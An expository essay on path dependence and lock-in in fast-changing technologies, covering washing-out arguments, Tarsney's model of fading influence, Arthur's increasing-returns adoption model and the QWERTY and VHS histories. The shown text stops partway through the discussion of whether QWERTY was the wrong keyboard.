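# Lock-in and path dependence in fast-changing technologies: does early influence last?

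## The question and the words it needs

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on earlier events and not only on present conditions. Economic historians took up the idea to explain why some technical standards, such as the width of railway track, outlive the circumstances in which people first chose them. It matters just as much to anyone who wants to steer a technology. Engineers, regulators and donors often put their effort in early, assuming it will still make a difference once the technology is a thousand times cheaper or has a thousand times as many users, but it is far from obvious that they are right.

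### An Englishman in 1780

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good), Ben Garfinkel (2018) described an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well. The change ahead was enormous, but Garfinkel thinks the man probably could not have done much that would have a lasting and foreseeable effect on today's world. He thinks the same of individuals who worked early on electricity, steel or the wheel.

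Garfinkel was responding to an argument that many in his audience found natural. It says that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will make the future very different, and that artificial intelligence will probably change it more than most technologies, so working on AI gives a person leverage over the future. Garfinkel more or less accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because a technology can transform the world without giving anyone leverage. Leverage in his sense requires an outcome that could go one way or the other, that will last far into the future, and that someone could have recognised as good or bad beforehand.

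In *Future Influence Is Hard*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a person a thousand years ago who has a rough idea of where civilisation is heading, including that an industrial revolution is likely within a few millennia. Even so, Hanson thinks, this person could at best mildly improve the chances of a family or perhaps a nation, mostly over the next few decades. He doubts that individuals have always had great influence over the distant future, so he thinks anyone who believes the present is very unusual in this respect should give concrete arguments for why. He adds that long-term influence nearly always works through the events in between, so someone who can't think of a way to affect the next era is even less likely to affect the one after it.

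How much do these examples prove? They rest on a failure of imagination, which is weak evidence, since neither Garfinkel nor Hanson goes through the record of what people in 1780 or 1018 actually tried. And Garfinkel himself mentions exceptions. Choices around the major religions have carried forward for thousands of years, and he cites the design of the US Constitution, which dates from the same decade as his Englishman, as the sort of case that makes people believe in lasting influence. He thinks such cases are few, and fewer still are those in which people could have predicted what would be good. (He doesn't conclude that AI is a bad area to work in. He knows of no area that offers high assurance of long-term impact, and he counts plausible routes to it as a point in AI's favour.)

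One serious reply to Hanson's demand for a reason is *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill grants that history has been in constant flux so far but denies that the flux must continue. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball still settles in one slot, and MacAskill thinks advanced AI could help history settle too. The analogy shows only that a turbulent past is compatible with a settled future. We would need separate evidence to tell whether history is in fact settling.

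### Counting in doublings

Years may not be the right unit for measuring how long an early choice lasts. Changes in the conditions around the choice threaten it, and in a growing technology those conditions track some measurable quantity, such as computing power, cost, capability or the number of users. We call this quantity the key variable, and each twofold increase in it a doubling (for cost, the matching step is a halving). If a quantity grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, each doubling takes the same amount of time. If it starts at N and doubles every d years, after t years it is N × 2^(t/d).

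The factors grow faster than most people expect. The last two columns of the table show how long each row takes with a doubling every two years and with a doubling every nineteen years. The two-year pace is illustrative. Nineteen years is how long the world economy took to double most recently, according to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

| Doublings | Growth factor | Years, at one doubling every 2 years | Years, at one doubling every 19 years |
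|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 190 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 380 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 60 | 570 |

Doubling times have changed a great deal. *What We Owe the Future* puts the world economy's growth in the agricultural era at around 0.1 per cent a year, or one doubling in about 690 years. Hanson's character, living a thousand years ago, could therefore have died of old age before the economy had grown by a tenth. Someone who starts working on a technology that doubles every two years will see it grow about a thousandfold in the first 20 years of their career.

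### Path dependence and lock-in

Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, writes that under path dependence, choices people make "on the basis of transitory conditions can persist long after those conditions change". Paul David, who did much to bring the term into economics, gives a stricter definition in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). He draws on probability theory and defines path-dependent processes in contrast to those that mathematicians call ergodic.

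In a made-up market, one of two standards, A or B, is dominant each year. If A is dominant, there is a 10 per cent chance that B displaces it by the following year; if B is dominant, there is a 20 per cent chance that A displaces it. After ten years, the chance that A is dominant is about 68 per cent if the market started with A and 65 per cent if it started with B. After twenty years the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and both chances are approaching two thirds. A market like this, whose long-run odds don't depend on where it started, is called ergodic. Writers on the long-run future call the fading of the initial difference washing out.

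If one rule changes, so that nothing can ever displace whichever standard leads at the end of the first year, the market has two possible final states, and early events determine which one it reaches. This fits David's negative definition, in which path-dependent processes are the non-ergodic ones, those unable to shake free of their history. He defines them positively as processes whose long-run distribution of outcomes evolves as a function of their own history.

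David's definitions concern the very long run, but a person who wants to influence a technology usually cares about a shorter period. If the two yearly chances of displacement in the first market fell to 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the process would still be ergodic and the effect of the starting point would still disappear eventually, but the gap between the two copies after a century would be 74 percentage points. For most human purposes, that is enough to say that history matters. So it is more useful to ask how long an early difference lasts than whether it lasts forever.

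Two critics of path dependence, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, associated it with unpredictability, as in the example of the butterfly whose wings cause a hurricane. David replies that this is a mistake, because the outcomes of some non-ergodic processes are predictable. Predictability matters to anyone hoping to exert influence, because if every process with a memory were unpredictable, early action could have lasting effects but no one could plan them. Path dependence also doesn't imply that the outcome is bad.

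Lock-in is the messier term. Puffert reports that David and his fellow pioneer W. Brian Arthur used it for a stable equilibrium, an outcome that nobody can profitably correct even if a better one exists. Writers on the long-run future often mean something much stronger. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses it for a state in which key facts about society, such as who is in power, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. A railway gauge can meet the economists' definition without coming close to meeting Karnofsky's.

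The definition that MacAskill considers the best available comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. Suppose four forms of government each have a 25 per cent chance of prevailing in the end, and after a war one has a 94 per cent chance and the others 2 per cent each. On this definition the war was a lock-in event, even if the winning form of government takes another fifty years to spread.

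MacAskill still finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests that change is impossible, whereas some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time but never do. Defining lock-in as any state that very probably persists doesn't help much either. A loose standard for what counts as the same state would include things that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one would exclude a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust. The definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman has no clear threshold, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". MacAskill takes it to describe a large amount of predictable path dependence, so he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". He has a point about the missing threshold, but "lock-in" is too well established to give up. It is best understood as a large and lasting reduction in the range of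 outcomes that remain likely, and it comes in degrees.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

Suppose an early choice does leave a mark. How much is the mark worth? MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, break the answer into factors. Take some feature of the world, such as the use of a particular keyboard, and some event that affects it. Let T be the total time for which the feature exists given the event, ΔT the part of that time which the event added, and ΔV the value which the event added. Then:

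- Significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value per unit of added time.
- Persistence = T, how long the feature lasts.
- Contingency = ΔT / T, the share of that duration which is due to the event.

Multiplying the three factors cancels everything except ΔV. The algebra is simple, but it is useful because people have to estimate each factor separately, especially the last. If an inventor's device stays in use for 200 years, but the inventor was only five years ahead of a rival with the same idea, persistence is 200 years and contingency is 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. The inventor therefore contributed five extra years of the device rather than 200.

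In the paper's worked example, a feature's value doubles each period, contributing 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over four periods. The feature would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and the event makes it exist in all four. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 9/2, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event added. The product is 9, of which 8 units come from the final period and only 1 from the first. When the value at stake grows with the key variable, bringing something about slightly sooner is worth little compared with making it last into the later doublings, which an early actor is also least likely to reach.

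Under uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues replace value and duration with their expected values, which unlikely but very long-lasting outcomes can dominate. For example, a standard with a one in ten chance of lasting 1,000 years and a nine in ten chance of lasting ten years has an expected duration of 109 years, 100 of which come from the unlikely case. In *Visualizations of the significance*, a forum post that explains the framework in pictures, Jakob (2022) points out that good data about the tail of a distribution are much harder to get than data about its middle. Estimates of expected persistence can therefore depend heavily on the part of the distribution that people know least about.

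The expected-value version also obscures the role of an effect's direction, which Garfinkel made explicit. Not knowing whether an effect will be good or bad is enough to cancel it from the calculation, however long it lasts. Suppose a choice will last a thousand years and nobody else would have made it, but it is exactly as likely to do harm as to do an equal amount of good. Persistence is high and contingency is 1, but the expected significance is zero, so the product is also zero.

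### Three tests for an early influence

It is clearer, then, to ask about direction separately. MacAskill's own conditions for persistent path dependence do so, as does Garfinkel's idea of leverage, and between them they yield three tests:

1. **Contingency.** Could it have gone otherwise, had a few early events been different?
2. **Persistence.** Does the difference last, compared with what would have happened anyway?
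3. **Foreseeability.** Could someone acting early have known which way the lasting effect would go?

Persistence is a matter of degree, and how long an effect must last to count as persistent depends on who is asking. MacAskill wants effects that last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, while an engineer choosing a file format might be happy with thirty years.

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill uses the example of the glyptodonts, giant armoured relatives of the armadillo. They died out about 12,000 years ago and may well stay extinct until the end of the universe, which would make their extinction about as persistent as an effect can be. A hunter who realised that he was looking at the last of them could also have predicted the direction of the effect of killing them. But MacAskill guesses that the extinction was not very contingent, because if those hunters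 had held back, some other group would probably have killed off the species later. He contrasts it with *Jane Eyre*, which would never have existed if Charlotte Brontë had not written it.

Jakob supplies a case that fails on persistence. The city of Oslo can spend a sum of money on flu vaccines for its citizens or on snow sculptures in the parks. The council is free to choose, and it knows that vaccines will mean less illness. By the following year hardly anything remains of either. (Strictly speaking, some people will be alive who would otherwise have died, and what they go on to do has effects of its own. But the council has no idea which way those effects run, so they are no help to a council that wants to steer the future.)

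Railway gauge passes the first two tests and fails the third. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that width on the coal tramways near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that if they had won, the worldwide history of gauge would have been different, perhaps far different. Nearly two centuries later, over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's width. But it is hard to say what even a far-sighted adviser would have told him in 1830, because engineers' preferences kept changing. By the end of that decade locomotive builders found his gauge cramped, and a wave of new railways used broader track. Better locomotives soon removed much of the advantage of broader track, and from the 1860s other engineers wanted narrower track, which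 could follow sharper curves through rough country. Many railway engineers today would choose something broader again if the choice were still open. Stephenson could not have known any of this, and he seems not to have been trying to shape the future of railways.

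## How fast an early effect fades, by the year and by the doubling

To apply the persistence test, we need some idea of how quickly effects fade. Much of the careful work on this comes from philosophers debating longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Longtermism depends on at least some present actions having good effects that last for centuries or much longer, and critics doubt that anyone can find many such actions. Much of the reasoning on both sides also applies to technical standards, though neither side is thinking mainly about them.

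### The washing-out hypothesis

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, discuss the critics' doubt as the washing-out hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the expected difference in value between the actions open to us shrinks so fast as we look further ahead that near-term effects usually matter most. They suggest counting the first hundred years as near-term. They accept the hypothesis for some decisions but deny it for a whole society deciding how to spend its money. Their argument requires only one option with large enough expected benefits in the far future.

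Even Oslo's flu vaccines may have actual effects that never fade, through the people they save, but nobody can tell whether those effects are good or bad overall, so they add almost nothing to the expected difference. Greaves and MacAskill think it is false that actual effects fade, but they take the same claim about expected effects much more seriously.

An early effect can avoid fading if it moves the world into a persistent state, meaning one the world tends to stay in. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares such states to the holes on a windy golf green, where the wind keeps moving the ball around the turf until it drops into a hole and stays there. For someone to have lasting influence, there must be at least two persistent states, one better than the other, and the world must not yet have settled into one when that person acts. Human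 extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. Human survival is less persistent, since the species could still die out later. Few technologies are as persistent as either. A railway gauge, for example, can last a long time, but a large enough shock can still change it.

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that options with large lasting effects are rare. He thinks that for most of what people can do, the probability of a long-term impact falls quickly as the impact gets larger. If the long-term impact of an action follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance that it does more good than saving fifty lives is under one in a million. Astronomically good outcomes therefore add almost nothing to the average. That conclusion follows from assuming a bell curve, and Thorstad doesn't claim that the assumption always applies.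 He relies instead on historical research, which has often failed to find lasting effects even where one would expect them, as in the bombed cities of Japan and Vietnam.

Thorstad's other main argument is that possible good and bad effects tend to cancel. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might equally crash into her chief opponent. Someone with little evidence about the distant future should give roughly equal weight to good and bad outcomes, and weak evidence should change those weights only slightly. Thorstad calls this cancellation "washing out", which is confusing because the effects may last even though we can't foresee whether they'll be good or bad.

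Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, shows how the two problems can look alike to someone making a decision. In his model, an altruist receives signals about an action's future value, and signals about the more distant future are noisier. If the noise grows fast enough, even an action whose effects appear to last forever has only a finite expected value today. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and argues that nobody can be justified in believing that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence on the future a billion or more years away.

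Thorstad allows exceptions, such as the Spaceguard Survey, a set of American projects that mapped roughly 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre for about $70 million. Extinction would be permanent, and astronomers have decent evidence about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so neither of his objections applies strongly.

The dispute is narrower than it first appears, because most options' effects could fade while at least one option's effects last. Thorstad replies that people choose only among options they have thought of. If one option in a thousand had large lasting effects, a random list of a dozen would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. That is a fair point about everyday decisions, but people who want to influence the future don't draw their options at random and can look for persistent states.

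### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney compares two ways of giving away a million dollars. One grant pays for public health programmes in developing countries and yields about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year lived in full health. Tarsney uses that total as his unit of value. The other grant goes towards reducing risks to the survival of civilisation, and he counts only its benefits more than a thousand years from now. He asks how slowly the second grant's effect must fade for it to be worth more than one unit.

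The second grant aims at a target state, S, in which an intelligent civilisation exists somewhere in the reachable universe. It raises the probability that the world is in S at the thousand-year mark by a small amount, p. Tarsney assumes that after that, events that cancel the grant's effect, which he calls exogenous nullifying events, arrive at random at a constant average rate of r per year. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant had helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out for lack of the grant, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilisation anyway. After either event, the grant no longer makes a difference.

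An early choice in technology can lose its influence because users abandon the standard, or because they would have adopted it by then anyway. An inventor who is only five years ahead of a rival loses influence after those five years, even if everyone keeps using the device, because the rival would have invented it by then.

With a constant rate, the chance that no such event happens in t years is e^(−rt). At 1 per cent a year, for example, it is about 37 per cent after a century. In Tarsney's steady-state version, civilisation never leaves the Solar System and produces the same value, v, every year. The expected value of the grant is then

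p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × v / r

where the integral adds up the chances of survival over the next 500 million years. (The approximation works as long as the effect will probably fade before that period ends.)

Tarsney deliberately picks pessimistic inputs. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets v at 600,000 units a year, which represents six billion people living good lives. Multiplying p by v shows that the grant is worth more than one unit only if r is below about 0.000000012, which means fewer than one nullifying event every 83 million years on average. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, and notes that the chance of another intelligent species evolving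 on Earth might alone exceed that rate.

In the cubic-growth version, civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, since that is how the volume of an expanding sphere grows. If n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t and w is the value each adds per year, the expected value becomes

p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

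Tarsney assumes an average of 300 million people per star. Under that assumption, the grant comes out ahead if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. As long as this growth dominates the result, cutting r to a tenth makes the grant about ten thousand times more valuable, because the effect lasts into a period when far more is at stake.

The thresholds depend heavily on the other inputs. Tarsney shows that in the steady-state version, a p of one in ten billion and a hundred times as much value per year would raise the threshold from 0.000000012 to 0.006. An average wait of 167 years would then be enough. Once we have decided what is at stake, we can use the model to work out how long early influence must last to be worth a given cost, but not whether it will last that long.

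We also shouldn't apply these rates to technologies. Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions or social values fade faster than changes to the odds of survival, because later generations can more easily undo them, or make them anyway if the first attempt fails. The effect of choosing a file format probably fades faster too, for the same reasons.

### Is the rate constant?

Many people believe that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", and that the risks will fall once it has better defences or has spread to other planets. If they are right, a constant rate based on today's level of danger would overstate how quickly effects fade.

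Tarsney grants that this is plausible but speculative. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but perhaps not much against engineered diseases or artificial superintelligence. Most of the risks that worry people most today were unimaginable a century ago. They arose as humanity's technology and industry advanced, and further advances may bring others. He also points out that his model only starts a thousand years from now, and any time of perils may well be over by then.

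This last defence works for his purposes, but it doesn't help someone trying to steer a new technology, for whom the first few decades matter most. There is little reason to expect a constant rate over those decades. A new standard might be easy to displace at first and much harder once millions of people rely on it, or it might be secure until a rival technology matures.

Thorstad raises a different problem. If the risks to civilisation are high, preventing one catastrophe achieves little, because another will probably follow. If the risks are low, pending catastrophes will be hard to identify and prevent. In the model, r is too large in the first case and p is too small in the second. There may be an intermediate level of risk at which neither problem is severe, but Thorstad is right that high risk doesn't automatically make an intervention more valuable.

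### Two clocks

Tarsney counts nullifying events by the year, but his remark about new risks suggests counting them by growth in capabilities. If threats appear because capabilities grow, ten years of rapid growth should bring more of them than ten years of stagnation. The same could be true of threats to an early technical choice. The arithmetic below is ours, not Tarsney's, and we made up the rates for illustration.

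Suppose an early effect has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each doubling of the key variable. Its chance of surviving n doublings is 0.9^n, which falls to one half after 6.6 doublings. That takes 13 years if the variable doubles every two years, but about two years if it doubles every four months.

If the hazard is instead 2 per cent a year, the half-life is 34 years however fast the technology grows. If the technology doubles every four months, thirty doublings take ten years, and the effect has an 82 per cent chance of surviving them. If it doubles every two years, they take sixty years, and the chance is only 30 per cent.

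| Hazard | Doubling time | Half-life | Chance of survival after 10 years | Chance of survival after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per doubling | 2 years | 13 years (6.6 doublings) | 59% | 4% |
| 10% per doubling | 4 months | 2.2 years (6.6 doublings) | 4% | 4% |
| 2% per year | 2 years | 34 years (17 doublings) | 82% | 30% |
| 2% per year | 4 months | 34 years (103 doublings) | 82% | 82% |

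Faster growth makes early influence end sooner if it fades by the doubling, but lets it last through more doublings if it fades by the year. Whether this helps an early actor depends on their goal. An engineer may want a safety feature to be present when the technology is a thousand times as capable, whenever that happens. If the feature has a 2 per cent chance of being lost each year, its chance of lasting that long is 67 per cent when capability doubles every two years and 93 per cent when it doubles every four months. An official may instead want a rule to remain in force twenty years from now. Faster growth doesn't improve the rule's chances if influence fades by the year, and it reduces them if influence fades by the doubling.

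An early effect can fade both with each year and with each doubling of the key variable. At the hazard rates in the table, the two contribute equally when the variable doubles about every five years. The faster it doubles, the more of the fading comes from growth rather than from the passing of time.

This affects how much we can learn from very old institutions. In the agricultural era, when by MacAskill's figures the world economy took about 690 years to double, an effect with a survival of 0.9 per doubling would have had a half-life of roughly 4,500 years. At the recent pace of one doubling every nineteen years, the same effect would have a half-life of 125 years. An institution that lasted a millennium in a slow era hasn't necessarily been through much. (The major religions have also come through the fast growth of the last two centuries, which is better evidence that they are sturdy.)

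### Which choices run on which clock

An early choice's effect seems most likely to fade by the doubling, rather than by the year, when the choice suits a particular scale. Software that stores a number in a fixed number of bits is an exact example, because each spare bit allows one more doubling. With eight spare bits, the design will last sixteen years if the stored number doubles every two years, and two years and eight months if it doubles every four months. An engineering method that works well for small machines may also fail once the machines get big enough, though less predictably.

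Legal terms and human lives are measured in years, however fast a technology changes. A patent usually expires twenty years after the inventor files for it, whether the technology has doubled ten or sixty times by then. Someone who learns to use a tool at 25 may keep using it until retirement. A board member's term doesn't end sooner because the company is growing quickly.

The effects of many early choices depend on both the years that pass and the number of doublings. A law that applies only to computers above a fixed speed may stay on the books for forty years, depending on politics. But if the speed of a typical computer keeps doubling, the law will go from covering a few exceptional machines to covering almost all of them. Similarly, a founder who wants to preserve a company's habits has to contend with both staff leaving each year and growth, because each doubling of the workforce makes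 at least half of it new.

We sorted these cases by reasoning about how each choice works, without measurements, and some could turn out differently. Growth can protect a choice as well as threaten it, if every new user makes the choice harder to abandon. If growth stops, effects that fade with each doubling stop fading.

### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far assume that we know how fast an effect fades, but usually we don't. Using an average rate instead can give a badly wrong answer.

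If an early choice is equally likely to be flimsy, with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each doubling, or sturdy, with a 99 per cent chance, then its overall chance of lasting thirty doublings is 37 per cent. This is the average of about 0.1 per cent for a flimsy choice and 74 per cent for a sturdy one. Averaging the two survival rates first gives 89.5 per cent per doubling, which implies a chance of under 4 per cent over thirty doublings, about a tenth of the correct figure.

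The risk that an early choice disappears falls with each doubling it survives, because flimsy choices tend to disappear early and leave mostly sturdy ones behind. If the choice is still there after ten doublings, the probability that it is sturdy has risen from 50 to 89 per cent, and its chance of surviving the next doubling has risen from 89.5 to 97 per cent. Tarsney similarly observes that uncertainty about his yearly rate makes the effective rate fall over time, even if the true rate never changes.

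Suppose someone gives space settlement only a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events occur no more than once per million years. In Tarsney's model, with otherwise cautious inputs, the grant is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programmes. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it makes the decision depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and many people doubt that we should reason that way.

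The example with doublings is less extreme, but it calls for some of the same caution. If we thought there was only a one in twenty chance that the choice was sturdy, its chance of lasting thirty doublings would fall from 37 per cent to just under 4 per cent, nearly all of it from the sturdy case. An estimate like this mostly reflects how likely we think the choice is to be sturdy. Surviving ten doublings would be good evidence that it is, but someone who wants to act early has to decide before that evidence comes in.

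## How an early lead in adoption reinforces itself

Popularity can help an early choice last. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, and a lead that began by accident can then grow until nobody wants anything else. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody minds which side of the road to use. At first some people drive on the left and some on the right, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. Something as trivial as a dog running into the road might determine which side wins, so winning doesn't show that a side was better.

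### Two technologies and a random queue

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People adopt one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and they keep whatever they choose. Half of them, the R-types, would prefer A if neither technology had any users, while the S-types would prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. If nA people have already adopted A and nB have adopted B, the payoffs are:

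| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-type | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here r and s are the amounts that each earlier adoption adds to the payoff. With increasing returns, both are positive. An R-type will choose B if bR + r × nB is greater than aR + r × nA, which we can rearrange as

nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r

R-types, who prefer A, switch to B once B's lead in users exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the value to them of one more user. S-types, who prefer B, switch to A once A's lead exceeds the same ratio for them, (bS − aS) / s.

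In a numerical version that Puffert gives, an R-type starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, an S-type starts with the reverse, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. The preference is therefore worth 2, each user is worth 0.1, and R-types switch when B is more than 20 ahead. (To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that people who are indifferent join the majority, so that a lead of exactly 20 is enough.)

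As long as neither technology is 20 ahead, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R-type arrives and down by one whenever an S-type does. The lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings from bets on a fair coin. When either technology gets 20 ahead, both types start choosing it, so its lead can only grow. These two limits are called absorbing barriers because the lead never falls back after reaching one. Arthur shows that the market will reach one of them sooner or later. With barriers at 20, this takes 400 adoptions on average, at which point the count is still close, at 210 to 190. By 4,000 adoptions, the leader has about 95 per cent of the market.

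In this model, who adopts first has a lasting effect on market shares only if returns are increasing, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good sites for dams run out. People then move away from whichever technology is ahead, and the market ends up evenly split whatever happened early on. The market also ends up evenly split if payoffs don't depend on adoption, because adopters' choices are then like a long run of coin tosses, which comes out close to half heads.

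### What a small push is worth

Suppose a government pays for five adoptions of A before the ordinary market opens. In a fair random walk, the chance of reaching one barrier before the other depends only on the distance to each. Without the subsidy, A starts 20 steps from each barrier, so its chance of winning is 20/40, or 50 per cent. With the subsidy, A starts 25 steps from the losing barrier and 15 from the winning one, so its chance rises to 25/40, or 62.5 per cent.

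Nothing in this model can undo the effect of the five adoptions, even when they are a negligible share of a million. The push changes the winner in one case out of eight, so its expected influence is modest. In the other seven, either A would have won without it or B wins despite it.

A late push can still work if neither technology has locked in. If B leads by 10, five paid adoptions raise A's chance from 25 to 37.5 per cent, the same gain as before. If B leads by 100, they only cut the lead to 95, and both types still choose B. Five adoptions could undo the lock-in if B has only just passed the barrier, but B's lead soon grows too large for that. At a lead of 100, persuading even an R-type to choose A would take a payment of more than 8 units, and that figure rises by 0.1 with each new user of B. Arthur points out that this makes it hard for a government to keep two such technologies in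 balance, as it might want to with road and rail. A small subsidy won't revive the one that has fallen behind, and one large enough to revive it will drive out the leader.

The example also assumes that the two types are equally common. Arthur notes that if they aren't, the random walk drifts towards one side. With barriers at 20, A wins about 83 per cent of the time even if only 52 per cent of people are R-types. If 55 per cent are, A wins about 98 per cent of the time, and five paid adoptions of B would raise B's chance only from about 2 to 5 per cent. Accidents therefore decide the outcome when people's preferences are nearly balanced. Otherwise the more popular technology almost always wins, and its victory is just as permanent but owes little to early events.

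### What the model leaves out

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. His adopters can't delay their choice to see which technology does better, and they don't think about what later adopters will do. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price. Payoffs also keep rising at the same rate forever, which is unlikely in practice. If people eventually learn all they can about using a technology, its payoff levels off, and Arthur finds that the two technologies can then share the market. In Puffert's example, if popularity could never add more than 1.5 units to a payoff, R-types would stay with A however far behind it fell, because they prefer it by 2 units.

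The quality of the technologies can also change at different rates. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, everyone has the same tastes. At first A gives a payoff of 10 and B only 4, but every ten adoptions add 1 to A's payoff and 3 to B's. The first person chooses A, which makes A look even better to the second person, and so on. After 90 adoptions A gives everyone 19, when B would have given them 31. Everyone chose sensibly, and together they ended up with the worse technology. (This example concerns a technology that never gets started. A rival that improves quickly without needing adopters could overtake A later on.)

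Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, reply that someone who could see those numbers would have a good reason to step in. A company that owned B could sell at a loss to early customers and charge more later. By our arithmetic, it would have to give up about 63 units over the first twenty adoptions. B would then be better than an unused A, and the company could earn the money back over roughly the next twenty. Liebowitz and Margolis complained that accounts like Arthur's rest on a "sterile model of competition". They listed what is missing, including rental markets, advertising and loss-leader pricing, in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

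This reply works when someone owns the better technology and knows that it is better. Nobody owned the standard railway gauge, however, and Puffert notes that lock-in often happens before anyone knows how good the alternatives would have become. Foresight about quality helps a market escape a bad choice, but Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. If people expect B to win, they have a reason to buy B now, even before its lead is large, so the market can lock in sooner.

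The contest between two video recording systems, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, shows how owners' decisions and the feedback from popularity can work together. According to research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues (1992) that Puffert describes, VHS got ahead because JVC shared it with several large competitors, the VHS group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity, and VHS cassettes played for longer. Early Betamax cassettes could not hold a full American football game. Distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to win. Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS won simply because customers wanted its longer playing time. Both explanations could be partly right. If the longer playing time was a temporary advantage, it affected the market long after the advantage had gone, but Liebowitz has since argued that VHS's larger cassette remained an advantage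 throughout.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee. The letters on Sholes's typewriter sat on metal bars that swung up to hit the paper from below. If two bars jammed, the machine printed the same letter repeatedly, and the typist couldn't see this without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent about six years improving the machine, during which he rearranged the keys from alphabetical order to reduce jams. In 1873 the arms manufacturer E. Remington and Sons took over production, and its mechanics made the final changes to the layout.

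QWERTY's early lead was small. The typewriter cost $125 and went on sale during an economic slump, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors soon had designs that avoided jamming, some by doing without typebars. One rival layout, the Ideal, had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY, and over the following decade the main manufacturers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

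David thinks touch typing was decisive for the QWERTY layout. It appeared in the late 1880s, and people taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Three conditions then locked the layout in. The first was what he calls technical interrelatedness, meaning that typists' training and offices' machines had to use the same layout. The second was economies of scale. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist made the layout more convenient for offices. The third was that the investment in training was hard to reverse. Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

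Relatedness and economies of scale have the same effect as the rising payoffs in Arthur's model. Arthur assumes that people stick to a choice once they have made it, and the difficulty of relearning explains why they do. David also thinks expectations were important. He thinks QWERTY's small lead may have been enough to guarantee its victory once buyers and typists began to expect it to win.

### Was it the wrong keyboard?

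David also made the stronger claim that the industry had standardised "on the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in the 1930s. In those experiments, retrained typists became so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

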